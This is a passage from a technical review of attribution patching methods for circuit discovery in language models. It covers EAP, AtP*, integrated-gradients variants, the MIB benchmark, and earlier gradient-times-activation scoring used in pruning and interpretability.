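The estimate of −12 is the gradient × input score of 12 with its sign reversed, as the identity implies. For the same pair of runs, the estimated effect is therefore 50 per cent too large in one direction and zero in the other.

The missed effect is the more serious error because of how Nanda recommends using attribution patching. He presents it as an exploratory tool for choosing which components to examine. A researcher can then correct overestimates by running real activation patching on the highest-scoring components, but will never run that check on a component that scored zero.

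On the John and Mary task in GPT-2 small, the attribution patching estimates agreed well with activation patching for head outputs and for the output of every layer except the first MLP. They were poor for that MLP and for the residual stream as a whole. Nanda's explanation is that a linear approximation is accurate for small changes, and one head is a small part of the residual stream. Replacing the whole stream at one position is a large change, and the stream carries many features that may interact.

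Normalization makes this worse, even close to the output, where Nanda had expected the estimate to be nearly perfect. Suppose the residual stream has only two entries, (1, 0) in the base run and (0, 1) in the source run. The model rescales it to length 1, and the metric is the first entry minus the second. Patching changes the metric by −2, from 1 to −1. But the gradient along the base vector's own direction is zero, because rescaling cancels any change in the vector's length. The estimate therefore includes the effect of increasing the second entry but not the effect of decreasing the first, and comes to −1.

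Nanda's remedy, known as freezing, is to treat the rescaling factor as a constant in the backward pass. In the example, this gives exactly −2. Kramár and colleagues point out that residual streams from two prompts usually have similar lengths but may point in different directions, as they do here. They expected freezing to help in such cases but left testing this to others. Nanda thinks freezing is justified only if the model does not use normalization to compute anything important.

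### From components to connections

To describe a circuit, researchers also need to know which components feed which others. Because the residual stream is a sum, a small change to the input of a later component v has the same effect whichever earlier component it came from. One gradient therefore serves every connection into v:

score of u → v = (u_source − u_base) · ∂m/∂(input of v)

Here u_source and u_base are the outputs of the earlier component u in the two runs. The scores of all connections into v add up to the score of v's whole input, a local form of conservation. Nanda had already given this formula in his post and tried it on pairs of heads. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) turned it into edge attribution patching (EAP), a method for finding circuits. They scored every connection, averaged the absolute scores over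 many pairs of prompts, and kept the connections with the highest averages.

The method they wanted to improve on was ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, had introduced six months earlier. ACDC searches by activation patching. It starts at the output and works backward, and at each component it tests the incoming connections one at a time:

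1. Give the connection its value from the source run.
2. Run the model and measure how far its predictions have moved from those of the full model. The measure is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and positive otherwise.
3. If the divergence has grown by less than a chosen threshold, remove the connection permanently. If not, restore it.

In Greater-Than, one of the test tasks, GPT-2 small has to complete a sentence such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 connections, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. But ACDC tests each connection once, using a forward pass each time, so the number of passes grows at most with the square of the number of components. Syed and colleagues overstate this growth when they call it exponential. Still, a small model requires tens of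 thousands of passes, while EAP needs three.

Syed and colleagues compared the methods on the John and Mary task, on Greater-Than, and on a task in which a small model fills in the parameter names of a Python docstring. They treated the circuits that earlier researchers had found by hand as correct, and measured how many of the correct connections each method recovered for a given share of wrong ones. EAP did best on two of the tasks, and ACDC on the third.

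This success is surprising because EAP's estimates were inaccurate. On the docstring task, they correlated only weakly with the true patching effects (R² = 0.27) and were on average about twice as large. Syed and colleagues examined the worst outliers by gradually moving a connection's activation from its base value to its source value. The metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off, so extrapolating from the initial slope overestimated the total change. All the outliers they show were connections from the model's embeddings.

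The result therefore shows that EAP's ranking is useful, but not that the linear approximation is accurate. The result also depends on circuits that people found by hand, which Syed and colleagues admit are imperfect. Scoring connections instead of whole components also seems to have helped EAP. Conmy and colleagues had already tested ACDC against a gradient-based importance score for components, adapted from a 2019 paper on removing unneeded attention heads, and ACDC did better overall. In their contribution statement, Syed and colleagues say that Conmy advised switching from components to connections, and that the first results better than ACDC's followed. They recommend running EAP and then ACDC on what remains, which worked better than EAP alone on the docstring task.

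Unlike ACDC, EAP cannot use the KL divergence from the base run as its metric. That divergence is zero in the base run and can't be negative, so the base run is a minimum and every gradient there is zero. All connections would score zero, for the same reason that h does in the first row of the table above.

### The two repairs in AtP\*

Kramár and colleagues, a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda, studied which important components attribution patching misses. They found two causes of these misses, proposed a fix for each, and called the combined method AtP\*.

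The first cause is saturated attention. An attention head scores how well a "query" vector from the current token matches a "key" vector from each token it can attend to, and the softmax function turns these scores into weights that add up to 1. When only one score changes, that token's weight follows an S-shaped curve that is almost flat near 0 and 1. Suppose a token has a weight of 0.9975 and the patch lowers its score by 12. The weight falls to 0.0025, a drop of 0.995. The linear estimate multiplies 12 by the slope at the starting point, which is about 0.0025, so it predicts a drop of only 0.03.

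The repair is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the linear estimate only for the rest of the network. For a query, this means combining the source run's query with the base run's keys to get the new attention weights w_new:

score of a query = Σ (w_new − w_base) · ∂m/∂w

where the sum runs over the tokens that the head can attend to. Keys need a similar calculation. With an efficient algorithm, the repair adds less compute than two forward passes for all queries and keys together.

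Saturated attention is an example of the flat-region failure that Shrikumar and colleagues demonstrated in 2016. *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, from the same year, averaged the gradient over a series of images between a black image and the real one. The fix in AtP\* is closer to DeepLIFT, whose slope, multiplied by the change in input, gives the actual change in output. AtP\* also uses the actual change in output for the softmax.

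DeepLIFT makes this replacement at every nonlinear function, while AtP\* makes it only at the softmax that directly follows the patched query or key. DeepLIFT also compares two complete runs, while AtP\* computes what the weights would be if only that query or key had changed, which is the quantity that activation patching measures. Kramár and colleagues cite no saliency papers. They credit the Taylor approximation to Nanda and to two papers from 2016 and 2017 on making image networks smaller or faster. This repair therefore looks like a partial reinvention, adapted for patching.

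The second cause is cancellation. A component can affect the metric directly, by writing to the residual stream, and indirectly, by changing what later layers do. Suppose the direct effect is +10 and the indirect effect is −9, for a total of 1. If the linear estimate of the indirect effect is 10 per cent too large, at −9.9, the estimated total is 0.1, a tenth of the true value.

The repair, called GradDrop, repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the resulting scores. Suppose that in a 12-layer model the whole indirect effect goes through one later layer. Blocking that layer gives a score of 10, blocking the component's own layer gives 0, and blocking any of the other ten gives 0.1. The scores add up to 11, and Kramár and colleagues divide by 11 instead of 12 to allow for the component's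 own layer, so the result is 1. This matches the true effect exactly only because of the numbers chosen here. GradDrop is meant only to stop such components from falling to the bottom of the ranking, and its score no longer shows whether an effect is positive or negative.

Cancellation was also a known problem in LRP, where it occurs among the contributions entering a unit and makes scores too large. In attribution patching, it occurs among the effects leaving a component and makes its score too small. GradDrop is better described as an extension than a reinvention, because none of the earlier rules blocks one layer at a time.

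The evidence that GradDrop corrects the problem it was designed for is mixed. Kramár and colleagues highlight three neurons in Pythia-12B, an open language model, whose ranking GradDrop improved drastically. Two of them had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, which fits the explanation that direct and indirect effects were cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so its low score must have had another cause, such as cancellation between two indirect effects.

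Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They measured how many forward passes it took to find the most important components and confirm them with activation patching. Plain attribution patching beat every alternative that did not use gradients, such as patching random groups of components, and AtP\* improved on it. In the case they plot, most of the improvement for attention components came from recomputing the softmax. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to affect different components on different prompts. They therefore recommended the full AtP\* only for single pairs of prompts. For averages over many pairs, they recommended only recomputing the softmax for attention components and using the plain method for neurons.

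### What has replaced them

Neither the original EAP nor the original AtP\* is now the usual choice for finding circuits. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses both a version of EAP that averages the gradient over several points and relevance patching, which replaces the gradient with an LRP signal. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) also uses averaged gradients.

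Newer methods still start from plain attribution patching and correct it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured its error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error was between 15 and 22 per cent across five models on the John and Mary task, and between 42 and 69 per cent on completing factual statements. Nanda's encouraging results came from the John and Mary task, so they may have made the method look more accurate than it is. The two error ranges are not fully comparable, however, because Zhang and Wang used matched names for the first task and replaced a token at random for the second.

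They trace most of the error to the network's response after the patched component, so they argue that local repairs such as those in AtP\* are incomplete. Their main evidence is that the curvature of a neuron's own activation function was almost uncorrelated with the curvature of the metric. This does not directly test AtP\*, which recomputes the attention softmax and does not use a neuron's curvature. They left AtP\* out of their comparison because it scores different components.

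Their own correction adds the next term of the Taylor series, at the price of a second backward pass for each component:

change in m ≈ g · d + ½ · dᵀHd

where d is the difference between the source and base activations, g is the gradient, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. For Llama-3.1-8B on the John and Mary task, this reduced the error from 20 to 8 per cent, and splitting the patch into five smaller steps reduced it to 3.5 per cent. On factual statements, the same model's error fell only from 53 to 49 per cent, even with five steps. A single correction would also do nothing for the example function, whose second derivative is zero at both h = 0 and h = 3. Zhang and Wang's error bounds assume smooth functions, which excludes ReLUs.

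Another approach is to measure some of the errors. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that on a given prompt, attribution patching tends to err in the same direction for many components. They patched a small sample of components exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. For neurons in Gemma-2-9B, the average error was 17 to 26 per cent lower than when the same compute was used to check the highest scores.

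All these corrections still need a contrasting prompt. *Beyond Patching* (2026) points out that such prompts are easy to write for tasks with a fixed template but much harder to write for natural text or multi-step behaviour, and it looks for methods that don't need them. Nanda's attention attribution already worked without a contrasting prompt, but it therefore lacked the control that one provides.

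As of September 2026, the leading method on the public leaderboard of *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery, learns its component scores by training. Arora and colleagues repeatedly replace the lower-scoring components' activations, in part, with values from the source run, then adjust the scores so that the model keeps its original behaviour. Their method's leaderboard score is 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. They also prove that the gradient in its first training step is a form of gradient × input, with the source run as the reference.

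## What do integrated-gradients steps add to circuit discovery?

Attribution patching takes its gradient at a single point, the base run. Integrated gradients (IG) averages the gradient over several points on the way to the source run, so it can register an effect that begins only partway along. In the example function m = 4 · max(0, h − 1), attribution patching gave a score of 0 for moving h from 0 to 3, although the metric rises by 8. Three steps, with gradients taken at the midpoints h = 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5, give

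3 · (0 + 4 + 4) / 3 = 8

The same three points give the correct −8 in the other direction. Three steps are exact here only because the threshold at h = 1 happens to fall on the boundary between two steps.

### Interpolating inputs or activations

Two papers brought this idea into circuit discovery in March 2024. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, added it to edge attribution patching (EAP) and called the result EAP-IG. Their procedure interpolates the model's input:

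1. Run the model on the base prompt and the source prompt, and store every component's output.
2. Mix the embeddings of the two prompts in several proportions, and run the model on each mixture.
3. Do a backward pass for each mixture, recording the gradient at the input of every component.
4. Average these gradients over the mixtures. The score of the connection from u to v is the average gradient at v multiplied by the difference between u's outputs in the two original runs.

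A mixture of the vectors for "John" and "Mary" corresponds to no word, but the network can process it like any other vector. Each step needs one backward pass, which covers all connections at once. Hanna and colleagues used five steps, so EAP-IG takes five backward passes instead of EAP's one, regardless of the model's depth. EAP-IG can also use the KL divergence as its metric, which EAP cannot, because the gradient of the divergence is zero at the base run but generally not elsewhere.

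Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, interpolated internal activations instead. They wanted circuits made of parts that are easier to interpret than neurons or attention heads, so they trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Their model, Pythia-70M, is tiny, but each dictionary had 64 times as many features as the activation vector had entries. In total, there were more than 600,000 features at every token position, too many to patch one by one. They moved a feature's activation from its source value to its base value in ten steps, leaving everything earlier in the network as it was in the base run.

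This version takes more compute. Two activations cannot be varied in the same run if one depends on the other, so the calculation has to handle the network's components one group at a time. With 12 successive groups and ten steps for each, it takes 120 backward passes. Marks and colleagues say this was feasible because their models were small.

Even a few IG steps take more compute than patching a single connection, but IG saves compute when there are many connections. Between two layers with 1,000 features each, patching every connection separately takes a million forward passes, while ten IG steps for each feature in the later layer take 10,000 forward and backward passes.

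The two versions can give different scores. Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit u = x² and the metric m = u². Let x be 0 in the base run and 1 in the source run. Patching u from 0 to 1 raises the metric by exactly 1. The gradient of m with respect to u is 2u, and with many steps the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Gradient used | Score of u |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 2u at u = 0 | 0 |
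| IG, interpolating the activation | average of 2u as u goes from 0 to 1 | 1 |
| IG, interpolating the input | average of 2x² as x goes from 0 to 1 | 2/3 |

If only one activation is interpolated and the steps are fine enough, its score equals the effect of patching it. If several activations are interpolated together, their scores add up to the effect of patching them all, a property called conservation. Interpolating the input guarantees neither result, because the hidden units do not move in a straight line when the input does. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit that includes EAP-IG, describes the method as interpolating activations and says it satisfies conservation. That is correct for the version by Marks and colleagues but not for the original EAP-IG.

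### What the first two papers found

Syed and colleagues had judged EAP by how many connections it shared with circuits that people had found by hand. Hanna and colleagues argued that overlap is the wrong test, because a circuit can share most of its components with a known one and still fail to do the task. They measured faithfulness, the share of the behaviour that survives when only the circuit is kept:

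faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing kept)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing kept))

Everything outside the circuit receives a replacement value, such as its value in the source run. A score of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the full model's metric. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, EAP's circuits were less faithful than EAP-IG's, although both overlapped heavily with the components earlier researchers had found by patching. This weakens the evidence for EAP described earlier, because recovering the listed connections did not ensure that the circuit worked.

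Marks and colleagues compared estimated effects with exact ones on subject-verb agreement, using sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", which the model has to continue with "does" and not "do". Attribution patching was generally accurate for features, but it underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream. IG improved the estimates there considerably. Nanda had already found attribution patching inaccurate in the same places in GPT-2 small, so the extra steps help most where the one-step method was known to fail.

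Marks and colleagues found that fewer than 100 features and error terms (what the autoencoders fail to capture) accounted for most of the behaviour, while about 1,500 neurons were needed to account for half of it. They applied the same attribution method to features and neurons, so this better-known result shows the advantage of features rather than of integrated-gradients steps.

Marks and colleagues also used their circuits to repair a biased classifier. It had been trained to tell professors from nurses on biographies of only male professors and female nurses, and it relied heavily on gender. There was no contrasting prompt, so they used zero as the reference. They found a circuit of 67 features and removed the 55 they judged irrelevant to profession. Accuracy on a balanced set of biographies rose from 61.9 to 88.5 per cent. This is good evidence that attribution to features can be useful,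 but without a comparison to one-step gradients it does not show how much integrated gradients contributed.

### How the methods rank on a common benchmark

Aaron Mueller and colleagues built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, to compare such methods on the same tasks. One of its two tracks tests circuit discovery. The tasks are the John and Mary task, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions and school science questions, and the language models range from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. A method scores all connections or components. The benchmark then keeps the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent, 0.2 per cent and so on up to the whole model, and measures faithfulness at each size. It summarizes the resulting curve in two ways:

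- The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. For this score, the benchmark ranks connections by signed score, so connections that work against the behaviour come last.
- The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better. Here the ranking uses absolute scores, because a circuit that matches the full model must include the connections that hurt its performance too.

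Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, list leaderboard scores for two small models. Each cell gives CPR first and CMD second:

| Method | GPT-2 small, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, John and Mary | Qwen-2.5, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.28 / 0.72 | 0.27 / 0.73 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 2.30 / 0.02 | 1.21 / 0.49 | 0.85 / 0.36 |
| EAP | 1.20 / 0.03 | 0.26 / 0.15 | 0.85 / 0.07 |
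| EAP-IG, interpolating activations | 1.82 / 0.03 | 1.63 / 0.01 | 0.77 / 0.05 |

The benefit of IG varies greatly by model and task. On the John and Mary task in Qwen-2.5, it reduces the distance to the full model from 0.15 to 0.01 and raises CPR from worse than random to 1.63. In GPT-2 small, it improves only CPR. On multiple choice, it slightly improves the distance but slightly lowers CPR. The version that interpolates inputs takes less compute, and it also generally beat plain EAP in *MIB*'s original results.

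On Qwen-2.5, exact patching has a distance of 0.49 on the John and Mary task, far worse than either gradient method, even though both exist to approximate it. One likely reason is that patching tests each connection while all the others still work, whereas the benchmark replaces everything outside the circuit at once. Connections that can stand in for each other therefore get low patching scores, even though removing all of them breaks the behaviour. So matching activation patching more closely does not by itself make a circuit more faithful.

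CPR rewards circuits with a faithfulness above 1, even though they outperform the model they are supposed to explain. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) attributes most of Arora and colleagues' lead in CPR to this overshooting. CMD penalizes overshooting, so it is the better guide to whether a circuit describes the model. On CMD, IG made a large difference in only one of the three columns above.

Later methods also used IG. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition based on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits. One entry, *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025), combined scores from EAP and both versions of EAP-IG. Brunello and colleagues instead searched for whole paths from input to output. With replacement values taken from a contrasting prompt, their method nearly matched exact patching on GPT-2 small, with a CPR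 of 2.24 and a CMD of 0.02. It did worse on the same task in Qwen-2.5, with a CPR of 0.35 and a CMD of 0.57. They suspect that their search found too few connections in the deeper model.

### The axioms and their origin in economics

The case for IG originally rested on axioms, properties that any reasonable way of dividing up an output should have. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used these in 2017:

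- Sensitivity: if the input and the reference differ in only one entry and the outputs differ, that entry gets a non-zero score. An entry that the function ignores gets zero.
- Implementation invariance: two networks that compute the same function give the same scores.
- Linearity: the scores for a weighted sum of two functions are the weighted sums of their scores.
- Conservation: the scores add up to the difference between the two outputs.
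- Symmetry: two inputs that play interchangeable roles, and have equal values and equal reference values, get equal scores.

Economists had studied the same problem as cost sharing. Suppose two departments use a facility whose cost is the product of their demands, and the demands are 2 and 3, so the cost is 6. One way to divide it is to raise the first department's demand from zero to 2, then the second's from zero to 3, and charge each for the increase in cost during its turn. The first pays nothing, because the cost stays at zero until the second has some demand, and the second pays 6. In the opposite order, the first pays everything. If both demands grow together in proportion, each department pays 3. This last method is called Aumann-Shapley cost sharing, after work that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledged that IG with a reference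 of zero is the same calculation.

Eric Friedman proved in 2004 that the only methods satisfying axioms of this kind are path methods and averages of them. A path method divides the change in output among the inputs by adding up each input's contribution along a route from the reference to the actual values. The straight line is the only single route that also satisfies symmetry. Researchers who apply IG inside networks have also argued for the straight line because it stays straight whichever axes one chooses. This matters for hidden layers because their activation vectors often have no natural axes.

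The axioms don't specify a reference. Zero may be a poor choice because some functions have a non-zero output at zero. Using each layer's average activation makes the references inconsistent across layers, because feeding one layer's average forward does not generally produce the next layer's average. Circuit discovery with paired prompts avoids this inconsistency by taking all its reference values from one real run.

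### Should attributions add up at all?

Conservation is the most disputed of these properties. In an online discussion of IG for hidden layers, one sceptic saw no reason to care about the derivative at the reference point, which may be far from anything the network normally computes. The sceptic also doubted that conservation was desirable and thought no sensible method could provide it. They raised the same objection to attribution in general, including for ordinary decisions with several causes.

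If two departments share a facility that costs 6, and the whole cost would disappear if either stopped using it, then each department's withdrawal would save 6. These two effects add up to 12, twice the actual cost. Assigning each department a share of 3 gives the right total but doesn't predict what either withdrawal would save. Activation patching measures effects like those of a withdrawal, while integrated gradients (IG) measures shares that add up to the total.

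A defender of conservation replied that scores without a fixed total are hardly attributions, because nothing limits how much credit a method can assign. The defenders also wanted a practical tool: a single number for how strongly two features in neighbouring layers interact, which would withstand simple counterexamples and help them find groups of features that work together. They granted that they had no principled way to choose a reference or to average over many examples. They averaged by taking the square root of the mean squared score, and the resulting scores do not add up to a fixed total.

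Both sides have a point, because their aims differ. Conservation is part of what it means to divide a total, but it can conflict with the right answer when the aim is to predict an intervention, as it does for the facility. Circuit discovery mostly doesn't need to divide a total or predict an intervention, since it uses scores only to rank connections and then tests the ones it keeps. The original EAP-IG does well on the benchmark without conserving anything at internal connections, which suggests that the practical gain comes from computing the gradient at more than one point and that the axioms contribute little to it.

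### A borrowed method

Circuit researchers borrowed IG from earlier work on attribution. Both papers from March 2024 name integrated gradients and cite Sundararajan and colleagues. Hanna and colleagues also describe plain EAP as essentially identical to gradient × input with a reference. So at least some circuit researchers knew the older literature by early 2024. Sundararajan and colleagues had themselves adapted the method from economics and credited that source.

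The researchers don't fit a division between Berlin and Anthropic either. Yonatan Belinkov, who wrote the Amsterdam paper with Hanna and Pezzelle, was at the Technion in Israel. Marks and colleagues, who included Belinkov, worked mainly at Northeastern University, MIT and the Technion. Belinkov also co-wrote *MIB* and the 2020 study by Vig and colleagues. IG therefore reached circuit discovery through researchers in natural language processing, a field that already used gradient methods to explain predictions.

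## Had internal components and paths been scored this way before?

Other researchers applied the formula to components inside the network before circuit researchers did. Explainable AI mostly scored inputs, whereas attribution patching and its edge version score the parts of a model. But from 2016 onwards, researchers also multiplied activations by gradients to score channels, neurons and attention heads, and several checked the scores by removing those parts. Scores for connections and paths existed too, though most were less like edge attribution patching.

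### Scores for pruning

Pruning means deleting parts of a trained network to make it smaller or faster, so it needs a quick way to find the parts that matter least. Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues (2016), at the chipmaker NVIDIA, developed one for image classifiers in *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference*. An image classifier slides many small filters over the image, and the grid of outputs from one filter is a channel. Their exact test set one channel to zero at a time and measured the change in the loss, the error that training minimizes. VGG-16, one of their networks, has 4,224 channels, so a full round of this test takes 4,224 evaluations. They replaced it with a first-order Taylor estimate:

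score of a channel = |a · ∂L/∂a|

where a is the channel's activation and L is the loss. Apart from the absolute value, this is attribution patching with the loss as the metric and a source activation of zero. They needed the absolute value because the gradient of the loss averages out to roughly zero after enough training, so signed scores would cancel across examples.

Molchanov and colleagues also compared the estimate with the exact test, as Nanda later did for language models. For a VGG-16 trained to recognize bird species, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.73 within a layer, with 0.95 in the first layer and 0.54 in the eighth. When they ranked all layers together, the correlation fell to 0.14, but rescaling each layer's scores brought it back to 0.73.

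Molchanov and colleagues report that Mikhail Figurnov and colleagues independently developed a similar pruning score in 2016. Yann LeCun and colleagues had published a forerunner of both, Optimal Brain Damage, in 1990. It ranked weights by the second-order term of the Taylor expansion, on the assumption that the first-order term vanishes after training. Zhang and Wang's 2026 correction to attribution patching adds a second-order term to the first-order one.

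The Berlin group also used the relevance scores of internal parts directly, not only as a step in computing scores for pixels. In *Pruning by Explaining*, Yeom and colleagues (2019) ran LRP on an image classifier, deleted the weights or filters with the least relevance, retrained the network if necessary, and repeated the process. They considered relevance a natural criterion for pruning because conservation ties the scores to the network's output.

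### Attention heads

Two papers from May 2019 scored the attention heads of transformers. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, gave each head a switch that multiplies its output by 1 normally and by 0 when the head is removed. The gradient of the loss with respect to the switch gives

score of a head = average over examples of |(head output) · ∂L/∂(head output)|

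They point out that this score is equivalent to Molchanov's formula. Conmy and colleagues later adapted the score as a comparison for ACDC.

Michel and colleagues first removed heads one at a time from a translation model. Only 8 of the 96 heads in the part that reads the source sentence had a statistically significant effect on translation quality, and removing four of those improved it. They then removed heads cumulatively, starting with the lowest-scoring ones. The translation model could lose 20 per cent of its heads without a noticeable decline, and BERT, a Google language model trained to fill in missing words, could lose 40 per cent.

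The gradient score gave a better order for removing heads than the exact effects of removing each head alone. Something similar seems to have happened later on the *MIB* benchmark, where exact patching of each connection sometimes produced worse circuits than gradient estimates did. Redundancy is a plausible reason in both cases.

Voita and colleagues (2019) adapted LRP to the transformer for a similar purpose in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*. They stopped the backward pass at the layer whose heads they wanted to rank, instead of continuing to the input words. They described the adapted method as measuring the association between any two neurons, so they did not regard LRP as limited to inputs.

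Researchers also used gradients to score heads in large language models before Nanda published attribution patching in 2023. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) applied Michel's formula to a model with 66 billion parameters, and needed only one forward and one backward pass over each dataset to score all the heads. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) used activation times gradient to find circuits in image networks. It appeared in June 2022, a few months after Nanda had worked on attribution patching. *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data* (2026) still uses Michel's formula, and tracks the scores over the course of training.

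### Scores for understanding hidden units

Other researchers scored internal units to find out what a network had learned. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) reported that activation times gradient was already a common proxy for a hidden unit's importance. In *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018), Chris Olah, who later suggested gradient-based approximations to Nanda, and his colleagues used it to estimate how much single neurons, channels and positions in the image contributed to an image classifier's output. Their interactive displays showed, for example, how much a detector for floppy ears had contributed to the answer "labrador retriever".

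"The Building Blocks of Interpretability" attached little importance to its choice of gradient × input, saying that almost any other attribution method could replace it. For positions in the image, the paper also altered the backward pass. Max pooling passes on only the largest of several values, so the ordinary gradient gives that value all the credit. The paper instead divided the gradient in proportion to the activations, much as LRP divides relevance. Researchers in the tradition behind attribution patching had therefore applied gradient × input to internal units four years before Nanda's project.

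Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018), in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*, used a less similar formula in a more similar experiment. Their score for a hidden unit is the gradient averaged over a chosen set of images:

influence of unit u = average of ∂m/∂u

They did not multiply the gradient by the activation, so their score measures sensitivity rather than contribution. But their metric could be the difference between two class scores, such as "sports car" minus "convertible", which is similar to the logit difference in circuit research.

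They also tested whether the highest-scoring units were sufficient by keeping a few units in one layer, setting the rest to zero, and checking whether the network could still recognize a given class. As few as 1 per cent of the units could match the full network. With the best choice of units, the reduced network found 71 per cent of the chainsaws in the test images, compared with 14 per cent for the full network. This is an early version of the faithfulness test for circuits. It has the same weakness as *MIB*'s CPR score, since a reduced network scores higher if it outperforms the full one.

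### Conductance and its closest rival

Dhamdhere and colleagues, two of whom had helped to invent integrated gradients, extended that method to hidden units under the name conductance. At each small step from the reference to the actual input, one multiplies the gradient at the hidden unit by the change in that unit's activation, and then adds up the products:

conductance of unit u = ∫ (∂m/∂u) du

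This compact form comes from Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), who proved in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that it equals the longer original formula. The scores within each hidden layer add up to the change in the output.

Conductance avoids a problem that reappeared in circuit discovery. In the earlier example with u = x² and m = u², conductance gives u the correct score of 1, while EAP-IG gives 2/3. Both methods move the input in the same way, but conductance multiplies each gradient by the unit's change at that step, while EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the unit's total change. Conductance conserves the total without additional backward passes, and it was available six years before EAP-IG.

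Dhamdhere and colleagues tested the scores by deleting filters from an image classifier one at a time. For each method, they took the ten highest-scoring filters on each of 100 images and compared each filter's score with how much deleting it lowered the predicted class's score. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.49 for Leino's influence measure.

Dhamdhere and colleagues discounted the first result, arguing that deleting one filter at a time is close to computing a gradient and so artificially favours gradient methods. They gave more weight to a test that used the highest-scoring filters as inputs to a new classifier. With five filters, those selected by conductance gave 69 per cent accuracy, and those selected by activation times gradient gave 57 per cent. But circuit researchers want to estimate the effect of changing one component, so the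 first result is good early evidence for attribution patching.

The closest precedent of all is a comparison that Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje included almost in passing in July 2018. They worked with a classifier of handwritten digits, used an all-black image as the reference, and scored hidden neurons by

score of u = (u on the digit − u on the black image) · ∂m/∂u

If the digit is the base run and the black image is the source run, this is the attribution patching formula with its sign reversed. The metric was the score of the predicted digit minus the average score of all digits. To check the estimates, they took the 10 per cent of a layer's neurons that differed most between the two images and set them to their values from the black image, which is activation patching of a group of neurons.

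The researchers tested the simple formula by patching and found it about as accurate as conductance in both layers. Its average error was 457 in the first layer, against 458 for conductance, and both had an error of about 255 in the second. DeepLIFT's default rules did better, with errors of 422 and 146. Computing the simple scores took about 14 seconds, compared with 564 for conductance with ten steps. The researchers still recommended other methods in most cases because the simple formula fails where functions are flat. Nanda accepted the same weakness in exchange for speed, and AtP\* later fixed part of it.

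### Neurons that store facts

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, took integrated gradients into the MLP layers of a language model. They gave BERT sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", with the probability of the right answer, P, as the metric. For a neuron with activation w, the score is

score = w · ∫₀¹ ∂P/∂w (αw) dα

which they approximated in 20 steps from zero. They kept only neurons that scored highly on several differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left about four neurons per fact.

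Setting those neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. For neurons chosen by activation alone, both changes were below 2 per cent. This comparison shows that activation alone is a poor guide, but it did not include a one-step gradient score, so it does not show what the 20 steps added.

Dai and colleagues' formula, as written, varies one neuron's activation at a time, so it approximates what a single forward pass with that neuron set to zero would measure exactly. But BERT has 36,864 such neurons, and they report an average of 13.3 seconds for a fact with nine prompts, so they presumably varied many neurons together. In that case, each score is one neuron's share of a joint effect. Marks and colleagues applied a similar calculation to learned features in 2024.

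### Connections

The simplest precedent for scoring connections again comes from pruning. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* points out that activation times gradient has a counterpart for weights, namely weight times gradient. In an ordinary layer, a weight w carries the amount u · w from unit u to unit v, so

w · ∂m/∂w = u · w · ∂m/∂(input of v)

The right-hand side is the edge attribution patching score for a source activation of zero, with the sign reversed. People who pruned individual weights this way were already scoring connections. The formula does not transfer directly to whole transformer components, because heads are connected through the residual stream and no single weight links one head to another. Edge attribution patching therefore needed a new definition of a connection, but it used the same arithmetic as weight pruning.

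*The Building Blocks of Interpretability* scored links between channels in different hidden layers, again by activation times gradient. Each score measures how much one channel contributed to another, not how much the link contributed to the output. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues worried that interactions between units could make the division of credit arbitrary across many layers. They considered attribution safe between adjacent layers, where the relationship is nearly linear.

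Attention provides a different kind of connection, between two tokens. In *Self-Attention Attribution*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020) scored each of these connections in BERT by integrated gradients. For the matrix A of attention weights in a layer,

score = A · ∫₀¹ ∂m/∂A (αA) dα

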